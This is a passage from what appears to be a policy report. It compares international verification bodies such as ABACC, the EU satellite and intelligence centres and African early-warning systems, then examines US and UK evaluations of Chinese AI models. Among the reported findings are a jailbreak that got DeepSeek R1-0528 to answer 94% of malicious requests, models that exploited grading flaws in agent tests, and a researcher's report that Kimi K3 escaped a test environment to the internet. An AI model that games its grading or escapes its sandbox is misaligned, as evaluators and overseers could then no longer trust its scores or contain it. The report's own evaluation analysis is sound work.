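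The waves also crossed the Chinese border without China's permission, and Kazakhstan's station recorded them. Recordings from outside the country are useful because a host can cut off its own stations. A 2020 American report alleged that China had blocked data from some of its sensors, according to The Independent. A foreign station cannot record what an AI model on a private server in California or Hangzhou can do. Outsiders have to run the model, which requires the owner's consent unless it is an open-weight model. If the owner sells public access, many governments can question the model at the same time and compare the answers. But the models most likely to meet the condition for a halt may not be on sale yet.

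Skilled staff would also be scarcer for AI. Many countries already employ seismologists because of earthquakes, so a national data centre adds little to the payroll. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Two features of the test-ban system could still carry over to a halt agreement. The first is its archive, where analysts could return to a recording from 2020 six years later with better methods and a specific time to look at. A halt agreement could require developers to keep sealed copies of their models and test logs, so that a government that doubted a finding could have the tests rerun later under supervision.

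The treaty also shows the risk of setting a limit that monitoring cannot reliably check. It bans every nuclear explosion, however small, but its sensors are reliable only from about 500 tonnes upwards. The National Academies judged that tests between 100 and 1,000 tonnes could help a country improve its weapon designs, so some tests below the reliable range could matter militarily. The 2026 dispute is entirely about that range. If a halt agreement depended on a level of AI ability that the available tests could not reliably establish, its members would end up in the same argument.

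## Regional pools: Brazil and Argentina, the European Union and Africa

The test-ban network depends on contributions from well over a hundred states. Neighbouring states have also tried to pool their efforts on a smaller scale, with very mixed results. How much such a pool can add depends mainly on whether it gathers evidence itself or only combines what its members provide. It also depends on who may see the results and who pays, since those who pay can cut the funding of a body whose findings they dislike.

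### Argentina and Brazil

Under military rule in the 1970s and 1980s, Argentina and Brazil each worked on uranium enrichment in secret, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After civilians returned to power, the two presidents began visiting each other's nuclear plants. In July 1991 their countries agreed to inspect each other and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to do it.

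ABACC collects its own evidence. Argentine inspectors check Brazilian facilities, and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the agency had 53 Brazilians and 47 Argentines on its list of inspectors in 2024 and called up 55 of them. The inspectors work in the nuclear industry at home and join ABACC only for particular missions. The permanent staff consists of six officers from each country and eleven administrative and support workers.

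The inspectors check each plant's nuclear material against the plant's declarations. In 2024 they made 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and 61 visits to check plant designs. They took 1,581 measurements with portable instruments, 49 samples of nuclear material and 56 samples to search for stray uranium particles. This work took 543 inspector-days, about what two or three full-time employees work in a year. In 2025 ABACC counted 119 inspections and 98 inspectors.

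A person who runs a fuel plant in Argentina knows how an operator could falsify the accounts, and Argentina has good reason to want to know whether Brazil is doing so. The two neighbours might still agree to overlook each other's secrets. The main safeguard against this is the IAEA, which signed an agreement with both countries and ABACC in December 1991 and inspects alongside ABACC.

Brazil has more than four times Argentina's population, but the two governments share ABACC's costs equally, and each appoints two of the four members of its governing commission. The public sees only totals and the conclusion, which for 2024 was that ABACC had found no evidence of a breach. A Chilean diplomat cannot examine the measurements behind that conclusion and has to rely on the IAEA's agreement with it.

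ABACC has apparently never accused either country of a serious breach, so nobody knows how the commission would handle one. ABACC is also much better able to check declared material than to find a hidden plant. Neither country has accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which would give international inspectors more access to undeclared sites.

In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its declared plant in Resende, saying that it had to protect the design. Brazil and the IAEA eventually agreed that inspectors would measure the uranium going in and coming out while panels hid most of the machinery. AI developers would like to protect a model's parameters in a similar way. Inspectors can check a uranium plant without seeing the machinery because the uranium that goes in has to come out somewhere. But accounting for every hour that AI chips have run would not reveal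 a model's abilities in the same way.

### The satellite agency France proposed in 1978

In May 1978 France's president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, proposed a far larger pool, an International Satellite Monitoring Agency within the UN. At the time the United States and the Soviet Union had a near-monopoly on detailed satellite photographs, and each decided which ones to show other countries.

In a memorandum to the General Assembly, the French government (1978) described three stages. The agency would first analyse images that the satellite powers gave it, then build ground stations to receive data directly from their satellites, and finally operate its own satellites. Members would pay compulsory dues, and the agency could also take voluntary contributions and charge for its services. If one state complained about another, the agency would need the accused state's consent to investigate,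 although a satellite can photograph a country without permission.

The UN asked a group of government experts, none from the United States or the Soviet Union, to study the idea. In their preliminary report, *Monitoring of disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security* (1979), they concluded that the agency could detect large weapons and facilities in images with a resolution of three to five metres. Identifying most types of weapon would require a resolution of about half a metre, which only a few national systems could provide. The experts thought the staged approach was technically feasible, but left open who should be allowed to see sensitive images.

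*Peacekeeping Satellites* (Dorn, 1987) summarises the cost estimates, in 1980 prices, from the experts' final report, the United Nations' *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency* (1981). An analysis centre would cost about $8 million to set up and $25 million to $30 million a year to run, plus the price of any images it had to buy. Ten ground stations would add $60 million to $80 million, and three satellites would cost around $1 billion. The experts pointed out that even the most expensive version would cost well under 1% of the world's yearly spending on arms.

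Of the 38 governments that sent the UN their views in 1979, 21 supported the idea without reservations, and only the United States and Cuba opposed it. Austria argued that almost every state was threatened by nuclear weapons that only the two superpowers could observe, and that this caused distrust. It also thought that an independent reading of the images might stop a superpower from starting a war by mistake.

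The American government replied that the agency was "neither feasible nor desirable". It expected the members to disagree about how to make decisions and who should control the images, considered the agency too expensive, and said that the parties to a treaty could verify it best themselves. Its most convincing objection was that analysts often need other secret information to make sense of a photograph, as Powell's pictures of the bunkers at Taji later showed. But this was also a reason to give other states more analysts and information, which Washington was not offering.

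Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA at the time, supported the American position but later called it a mistake. He said the United States had wanted "exclusive control over the data". His account is more credible than most explanations of a government's motives because he was criticising a policy he had backed.

The Soviet Union objected that the agency's legal status was unclear and that it would monitor states without any link to actual disarmament. The General Assembly first voted for a study by 121 to 0, with the Soviet Union and the United States among the 18 abstentions. In December 1982 the Assembly voted 126 to 9 to ask for practical arrangements, with the Soviet Union opposed and the United States abstaining.

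The next year the secretary-general, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, told the Assembly that it would have to agree on a process and a legal framework before anything could happen. According to Dorn, the Assembly has not formally considered the proposal since. The first stage was cheap, but it relied on images from the two governments that did not want the agency. The third stage would have avoided this problem, but nobody offered the billion dollars. Even France, which had a commercial interest in developing satellites, cut the budget for its own military satellite in 1982.

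Since then, companies have provided much of what France wanted. They now sell images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres, finer than the experts of 1979 asked for. A small state can buy a picture of nearly any place, but it first needs a reason to look there, as the IAEA did at Dair Alzour, and it needs somebody who can interpret the picture.

### The European Union's satellite centre

Several Europeans responded to the deadlock at the UN by proposing a regional version of the French plan. In 1993 the Western European Union, a defence alliance that has since dissolved, opened a satellite centre near Madrid that resembled the plan's first stage. Its analysts interpreted images for treaty verification and crisis management and trained others to do so. Hashimoto's *Multilateral Verification Organizations* (1995) reports that by 1995 the centre had used only commercial images but had still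 produced useful work.

The European Union took over the centre in 2002. The centre still owns no satellites. It buys commercial images and receives others from member governments that own satellites, such as France and Italy, and its staff interpret them. Member states pay according to the size of their economies and can ask for an analysis. The EU's diplomatic service says in its May 2026 progress report on the union's defence plan that member states have been getting more timely and more autonomous geospatial intelligence (EEAS 2026).

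"More autonomous" probably still means somewhat dependent. In March 2025 the American government temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images supplied through an American programme. European buyers of American images could face the same problem if they wanted to check a claim that the American government did not want checked. IRIS (2026), a French think tank, argues for joining Europe's national systems in a federation. This would reduce dependence on American companies but increase dependence on the few members with good military satellites, above all France.

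Within those limits, the centre can give Estonia or Portugal a second reading of a photograph by people who do not work for the state that supplied it. Such a reading could have helped the Dutch ministers who relied on American and British claims about Iraq, at least with the claims that rested on photographs.

### The European Union's intelligence centre

The Intelligence and Situation Centre in Brussels (INTCEN) has a weaker position because it does not run spies or intercept messages. Gruszczak's *Prospects for stronger and more effective European intelligence cooperation* describes how INTCEN grew out of a small analytical unit. It combines reports that national intelligence services choose to send with diplomatic reporting, public information and the satellite centre's work, then writes classified assessments for EU institutions and member governments. The EU pays for it, and national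 services lend it some of their staff.

The European Union's military staff also has an intelligence directorate. Since 2007 it has written some assessments jointly with the union's civilian intelligence centre, through the Single Intelligence Analysis Capacity. The directorate relies mainly on public sources, supplemented by voluntary contributions from national military services, according to Finabel (2025), an organisation of European armies.

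An INTCEN analyst who sees two national reports contradict each other can ask why, but no member state has to answer, and the analyst cannot send anyone to find out. In the winter before Russia invaded Ukraine, INTCEN would have had French and German doubts that Russia would invade, warnings from the Baltic states, and no source of its own in Moscow to help it choose between them.

Europeans have proposed several reforms since then. News emerged in November 2025 that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen planned an intelligence unit inside the Commission's secretariat. Höller (2025), in *The European Union wants its own intelligence branch*, notes that sharing intelligence has long been sensitive because EU members have different political allegiances. Charter97 (2025), a Belarusian news site relaying another outlet's report, quotes an unnamed source who argued that the Commission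 knew a lot but had to bring it together to be useful to partners: "you have to give something to get something."

The diplomatic service, which runs INTCEN, opposed the plan because it feared duplication. In February 2026 the European Commission (2026) proposed more money and staff for the existing joint arrangement as part of a counter-terrorism plan. By June the diplomatic service was considering a stronger coordinating role for INTCEN, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The European Union Is Strengthening Its Intelligence Capabilities* (2026).

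The Commission went ahead with its own unit anyway. Carrer (2026), in *Von der Leyen mette il primo mattone dell'intelligence Ue*, reports that in July the Commission created a permanent secretariat for its Security College, where commissioners discuss security, and chose Ilkka Salmi, a Finnish former head of INTCEN, to run it. According to Intelligence Online's *Bientôt des espions auprès d'Ursula von der Leyen ?* (2026), von der Leyen was also to get officers to liaise with national services, despite some reluctance.

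The Russian site Pronedra, citing the news outlet *Rapporteur*, reported that the secretariat had started work by early December with staff on loan from six countries, including France, Germany and the Netherlands. Kaja Kallas, who heads the diplomatic service, again warned of duplication. The secretariat is to write briefings from existing information, and no one has announced a plan for it to collect intelligence.

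The secretariat may well help commissioners see how a threat affects trade or energy policy. But it adds no new source, and it creates a risk of circular reporting within a single organisation, because its briefings and INTCEN's assessments may rest on the same national report.

### Africa's warning systems

The African Union has 55 members and far fewer resources than Europe. Its Continental Early Warning System, which the members agreed to set up in 2002, watches for signs of war, coups and mass violence. Analysts in Addis Ababa gather information from the news and from reports by the union's field offices and the warning systems of regional blocs, but they do not spy. European donors have paid for much of the system's development.

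Some regional systems work more locally. The Intergovernmental Authority on Development (IGAD), a bloc of East African states, began its system with local monitors who reported on cross-border cattle raids. *High Expectations*, a study of the warning systems of the African Union, IGAD and the West African bloc ECOWAS, notes that local officials and community groups can respond to warnings in such systems. Most government-run systems, however, send confidential warnings mainly to senior political leaders.

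Researchers regard the gap between warning and action as the chief weakness of such systems. Earlier studies had identified this gap in the African Union's system, and *Biting the Bullet* (Masara, 2021) examines it. The union reviewed the system's effectiveness at a four-day meeting in Kigali in November 2025, according to ACCORD, a South African organisation that took part. The record may look worse than it is, because if a confidential warning leads a president to compromise and no war follows, outsiders may never hear about it.

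Governments may not act on a warning even when all of them have heard it, as happened with Burundi. In December 2015, with political killings increasing, the African Union's Peace and Security Council authorised a force of 5,000 to protect civilians. President Pierre Nkurunziza threatened to fight the force. The following month Africa's leaders met and decided not to send it without his consent. They had enough information, but few wanted to set a precedent for sending troops into a member state against its will.

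ECOWAS did act in the Gambia in January 2017, after President Yahya Jammeh lost an election and refused to leave. Troops led by Senegal entered the country, and he went into exile within days. Everybody knew who had won, and Senegal, a neighbour with a capable army, was willing to intervene. Neither case depended on secret evidence, which suggests that better warnings alone would not have closed the gap.

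African governments share secret information through a separate body, the Committee of Intelligence and Security Services of Africa, which they founded in Abuja in 2004. Earlier that year, a tip from South African intelligence had helped Zimbabwe arrest mercenaries on their way to overthrow the government of Equatorial Guinea. The committee lets national services exchange information and advise the African Union's leadership. Like INTCEN, it depends on what those services choose to share. It publishes very little, so there is no good way to tell how often its reports have changed a decision.

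### Why members hold back

| Pool | Where its evidence comes from | Who pays | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABACC | Its own inspections, samples and cameras | Argentina and Brazil equally | Both governments and the IAEA; the public gets a summary |
| EU satellite centre | Images it buys or receives, which it interprets itself | Mainly member states, by size of economy | EU institutions and member governments |
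| EU intelligence centre | Members' voluntary reports, diplomats and public information | The EU, with some staff on loan from members | EU institutions and member governments |
| African early-warning system | News, field offices and regional blocs | The African Union and foreign donors | Mainly senior African Union leaders |
| French satellite agency (never built) | Satellite powers' images, then its own | Compulsory dues, donations and fees | Never settled |

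A pool that only combines members' reports may require more trust than mutual inspection does. Argentina and Brazil were rivals when they began inspecting each other's nuclear material, and most EU members had been allies for decades before they pooled intelligence, yet Argentina and Brazil show each other much more. An Argentine inspector can measure uranium in Brazil without having to trust a Brazilian report. A French official who reads a Polish service's summary in an INTCEN paper has to trust both that service and its source, because there is nothing to inspect.

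Free-riding is also harder in a pool of two. If Argentina stopped sending inspectors, it could no longer see for itself what Brazil was doing. By contrast, a service that gives INTCEN nothing can still expect its government to receive the assessments, so it has little reason to risk a good source by sharing. Services therefore prefer to trade with a few partners, from whom they can withhold information if they get nothing back. Compulsory dues can pay for a ground station or an analyst, but no government can check whether another has shared its best intelligence.

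The fear of leaks also grows with the number of members. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each member has a 2% chance of leaking something serious in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 4% in a pool of two, 42% in a pool of 27 and 67% in a pool of 55. After Austrian police raided Austria's domestic intelligence agency in 2018, other European services reportedly shared less with the country. In October 2025 several European news outlets reported that Hungarian intelligence officers posing as diplomats had tried to recruit EU officials in Brussels during the 2010s. The Hungarian government dismissed this as a smear.

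Outsiders can also cause a leak. In 2018 *Le Monde* reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters, which China had built and paid for, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China and the African Union both denied it. If the report was right, a great power had access to the files of a body meant to help Africans judge events for themselves.

Pooling does not remove dependence on a large supplier either. An intelligence service usually needs a foreign partner's permission to share that partner's secrets. The Italian or Polish government might therefore be unable to give INTCEN something it learned from the CIA. If the United States let several governments share it, INTCEN would risk circular reporting again. A regional body that judged AI evidence would face the same risk if its members all got their information from the same American or Chinese officials.

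Mutual inspection avoids this, but only for states that have something to inspect. The United States and China could send engineers into each other's AI laboratories because each would like to see what the other has. Kenya and Chile have no frontier laboratory to open in return, so they would need a third party to take part in the inspections and let them read its conclusions. The IAEA does this for the neighbours of Argentina and Brazil.

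## American findings about Chinese AI models, 2025–26

The United States has published a series of findings about Chinese AI models since 2025. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so Kenya and Chile, which have no frontier laboratory to open to inspectors, could test them without the developer's consent. They and other states can repeat many of the tests behind the American findings, but they can check much less of what American agencies said in September 2026 about how Chinese companies built the models.

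### The tester and its mandate

Most of the findings come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Department of Commerce. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick formed it from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the federal government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Terrill 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). The reports discussed here use the old name.

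NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include assessing "adversary" systems and looking for backdoors in them. The centre is also supposed to help ensure American dominance of international standards. Its engineers may be scrupulous, but they work for a department that wants American products to win, so other governments have good reason to check its scores where they can.

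### DeepSeek, September 2025

The first report compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the testers used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark.

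The best American model's lead over DeepSeek's V3.1 varied by subject. In December 2025 CAISI published scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, alongside scores for most of the models it had tested earlier. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, V3.1 scored 36.7% and the best American model 66.7%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, they scored 89.0% and 90.2%.

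CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a form of words that gets round a model's refusals. R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, and the American models to 8%. DeepSeek's models also echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights and not through the company's service. The results therefore describe the models without any filters that the company adds.

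In the press release, Lutnick went further than the testers, saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The testers had written that including a model did not mean it was superior "on any specific task or in general", and that their measurements had known limitations, as MeriTalk pointed out. Lutnick credited President Trump's AI Action Plan, which also encourages allied countries to adopt American AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. The report therefore also helped promote American AI to those countries.

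The software developer Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science" and said there was no evidence of backdoors or spyware. That is a fair answer to Lutnick's talk of danger, but NIST's summary does not allege any backdoors, and the objection has no bearing on the test scores. Anyone who doubted the scores could download the three DeepSeek models and run the public benchmarks.

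### How CAISI arrived at eight months

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Questions public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimated from a sample) | Yes |
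| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 | No |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 81 | 79 | 74 | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 | No |
| FrontierScience | Expert science problems | 79 | 72 | 74 | Yes |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96 | 91 | 90 | Yes |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 | Yes |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 | Yes |
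| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 | Yes |

DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on four of the seven public tests and came within a point of it on another. It trailed far behind on three tests, two of which were held-out, meaning their questions are secret.

To turn such scores into one number, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations, item response theory. Each model gets one ability value and each task one difficulty value, and the chance of success depends only on the difference:

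chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once. CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and gave equal weight to each of five fields: hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It then stretched the scale so that 200 points mean about three times the odds of solving a task, and 400 points about nine times. (Its later reports say ten times for 400 points, because the "three" is rounded down from about 3.2.)

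DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, and about 61% of the time on one that DeepSeek solves 10% of the time.

The last step was to find an older American model about as capable as DeepSeek. This was GPT-5, released eight months earlier. The figure therefore measures the time between public releases. It excludes any models American companies were using internally, and it would change if American progress sped up or slowed down, even if the Chinese models stayed the same.

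CAISI gives a margin of error of 28 points either way for DeepSeek's score. If GPT-5 scored about 800, the American frontier had risen by roughly 58 points a month, so the margin equals about half a month of progress. The choice of tests matters far more than this margin. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

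In response to the suspicion that it picked unflattering tests, CAISI says it committed to the set before seeing the results. Outsiders cannot confirm this, but they can see whether the set stays the same. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reused eight of the nine tests in the table, which supports CAISI's claim. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek had one of its worst results, and added a hacking test called ExploitBench. The report found a gap of about six months, and some of the narrowing may come from the change of tests.

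CAISI searched the logs of its own agent tests and found that some models had obtained solutions and others had exploited flaws in the grading. Brazil or Indonesia cannot rerun the secret tests that guard against some of this, but they could write their own. Two or three programmers could devise a few dozen tasks that no model has seen and give them to DeepSeek's model and to commercially available American models. If the ranking came out the same, that would confirm CAISI's result better than repeating its test would, because the new tasks would not share its flaws.

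### Other estimates of the gap

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured only hacking, using its own tests. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, DeepSeek matched an American model five months older, and GLM-5.2 matched models four months older. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, which requires long planning, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek did worse. The institute considers this result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations than short tasks. Overall, it estimated a lag of four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

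CAISI also found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on hacking. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the private testing company Irregular placed it in a similar range to GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 but found it less reliable. Z.ai itself made the more flattering claim that the model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that GLM-5.2 had matched Anthropic's restricted Mythos model at finding software flaws, citing tests by the security company Semgrep. In CAISI's ExploitBench results, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%. These findings can both be right, because Semgrep tested whether a model could spot a flaw, while ExploitBench tested whether it could build a working attack from one. A government that read only the headlines that summer could have concluded that China had caught up or, from The Decoder's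 *China is falling behind in the AI race*, that it was losing ground.

The testers agree more about what GLM-5.2 can do than about how many months behind it is. This is encouraging for a halt agreement, because the finding that triggers a halt would probably concern a specific ability. Small choices in testing still affect the scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics results were 5 to 10% lower until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and UK AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models because the institute did little to draw out their best performance.

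Such tests are cheap to repeat. UK AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at the simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A small state would find it harder to hire people who can tell whether a failure was due to the model or to the test set-up.

The lag limits how useful open weights would be for a halt. If the strongest open-weight model trails the closed ones by four to eight months, some closed model has probably had a dangerous ability for about half a year before outsiders can confirm it for themselves. By then anyone can download a model with that ability, and states cannot recall the copies by agreement.

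### Kimi K3 and the British signature

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, so other governments would have had to take its findings on trust for the first few days.

On ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The attack on the simulated corporate network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5.

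But K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody gave it initial access. If a halt depended on whether a model could do this at all, that single success would matter more than the average. The simulation was easier than a real network because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route through that had been built in deliberately.

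The assessment was preliminary. The institutes ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone. GLM-5.2's score of 24% differs from the 21.4% in CAISI's own report that month by more than the stated error, and neither document explains why. An outsider with the weights and the public test could check which score is more accurate.

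Britain's participation meant that a second group of experts looked at the results and had to agree on the wording, but it did not produce a second result, so the assessment counts only once. UK AISI's separate study of GLM-5.2 is stronger confirmation, because it used different tasks and came close to CAISI's result. The two institutes' results are still not fully independent, because CAISI runs many of its tests with Inspect, the British institute's software, and an error in Inspect could affect both.

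Britain also has an interest in staying on good terms with Washington, which can cut off its access to closed American models. A matching result from India or Brazil would therefore persuade more governments than a British one. But the alliance matters much less than it did when Germany seemed to confirm Powell's claims in 2003, because the test is public and any competent laboratory can download Kimi K3's weights and run it. In 2003, nobody outside two intelligence services could question the informant known as Curveball.

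This is true only of the Chinese half of the comparison. The institutes tested the closed American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower the scores, and customers cannot buy those versions. An outsider could confirm K3's 32%, but would have to trust the two governments about how far ahead the American models were.

### Reports that nobody outside has seen

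Repeating a published test can expose a false score, but it can't reveal results that a government has chosen not to publish. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the congressional committee on the Chinese Communist Party, raised this problem in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August 2026 (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats 2026). He wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although it is supposed to study both under the AI Action Plan. He also cited press reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing model assessments, and asked Lutnick to explain.

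The first complaint is easy to check. In the censorship section of its December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The published reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have no such figures. Outsiders can't check the second complaint, since only officials know what the unpublished assessments contain or how many there are.

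Khanna belongs to the opposition and had a political reason to write. He also pointed to upheaval at the top of CAISI, whose head, Collin Burns, was out after four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. But the missing censorship scores would have embarrassed Chinese companies, so their absence doesn't fit the theory that politics always makes American findings harsher on China. CAISI also published some findings that were unwelcome to American companies, which makes its other findings more believable. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models more expensive than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried on GLM-5.2 had worked.

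Medical researchers dealt with a similar problem by registering trials before running them, so that others would notice if an unwelcome result went unpublished. The parties to a halt agreement could ask official testers to register their tests in the same way. States without laboratories would then at least know how many results they had not seen.

The letter also shows that outside testers can add to the government institutes' findings. It cites a researcher's report that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and reached the open internet. The British and American institutes had reported no such escape in July.

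### The charge of copying

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of using distillation to copy American models. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, and developers often do it legitimately with their own models. The agencies said the companies took billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models, used resellers to get round regional restrictions, and made distillation the core of how they build AI. They also said the Chinese government "likely" knew about this.

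Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, called the detail on each company "unusually specific", and specific claims are easier to check. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September, but DeepSeek had already released R1 in January 2025. Later versions of R1 and V3 may explain part of this discrepancy, but Sonnet 4.5 cannot have been part of a campaign that ended in mid-2025. The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", names under which OpenAI never sold a model.

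These errors look like careless drafting and do not show that the charge is false. A wrong date showed that the Niger letters were forged, but here it shows only that nobody checked the list properly. That is still a reason for caution about the claims that outsiders can't check.

The agencies were right to call DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million misleading. They objected that it leaves out the cost of data, and DeepSeek's own technical report had said that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

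A third date weakens the strongest claim. The agencies wrote that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot could have used the data only in the last few weeks of development. The data could still have improved K3 noticeably, but it is hard to call it the core of the model's development. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert likewise argued that the Chinese companies' ability to keep up is "really not a distillation story".

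The main evidence would be in American companies' records of accounts and requests, which neither Kenya nor China can inspect. Open-weight models provide only weak evidence. If a model calls itself Claude or repeats Claude's usual phrasing, its developer may have trained it on Claude's answers, or its training data may have included web pages containing AI-generated text. The claim about what the Chinese government knew could rest only on intelligence or guesswork.

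DeepSeek had given the second explanation a year earlier, in material published with its *Nature* paper on R1. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers from OpenAI models, and that it had not intentionally included OpenAI output in the last phase of that training. This denial covers only the base model, while several items on the agencies' list concern fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on example answers, so the denial and those items could both be true.

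No foreign agency signed the advisory. In 2023 British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies had joined the same three American ones in accusing Chinese state hackers in the Volt Typhoon case. Their absence this time is weak evidence that they doubt the charge, since the alleged victims were all American companies and the allies may have had nothing to contribute. But a dependent state has only one government's word for the charge, and that government got its information at least partly from companies that compete with the accused.

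The charge of copying would matter less to a halt finding than the tests, because a model that can break into a company's network is equally dangerous whether its developer copied the skill or invented it.

### Chinese tests of American models

No Chinese government body appears to test American models and publish the results as regularly as CAISI does with Chinese ones. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory included American models in a risk study in July 2025 and concluded that no recent frontier model from either country had crossed its red lines.

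States that want evidence from both sides get detailed American measurements of Chinese models but very little Chinese evidence about American ones, in large part because the strongest American models are harder to access. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on servers it controlled, without asking Z.ai. The strongest American models are closed, and their developers do not offer them in China. A tester in Beijing would have to use the kind of reseller criticized in the September advisory, and would get the version with all its safeguards on. Chinese testers can download gpt-oss and other American open-weight models, but these are weaker than the closed ones.

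They can check those measurements only as long as Chinese companies keep publishing their weights. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay was sensible, and Z.ai later released the weights. But a developer with a more dangerous model would have a stronger reason to keep it closed, and members of a halt agreement would most need independent evidence about such a model.

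## Mythos and the June 2026 order: evidence other governments could not see

Anthropic had made that choice four months earlier with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that it would not sell the model to the public, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, all American, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. They would use the model to repair their own software before attackers had anything similar. More than 40 other organisations got access.

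### What outsiders could check in April

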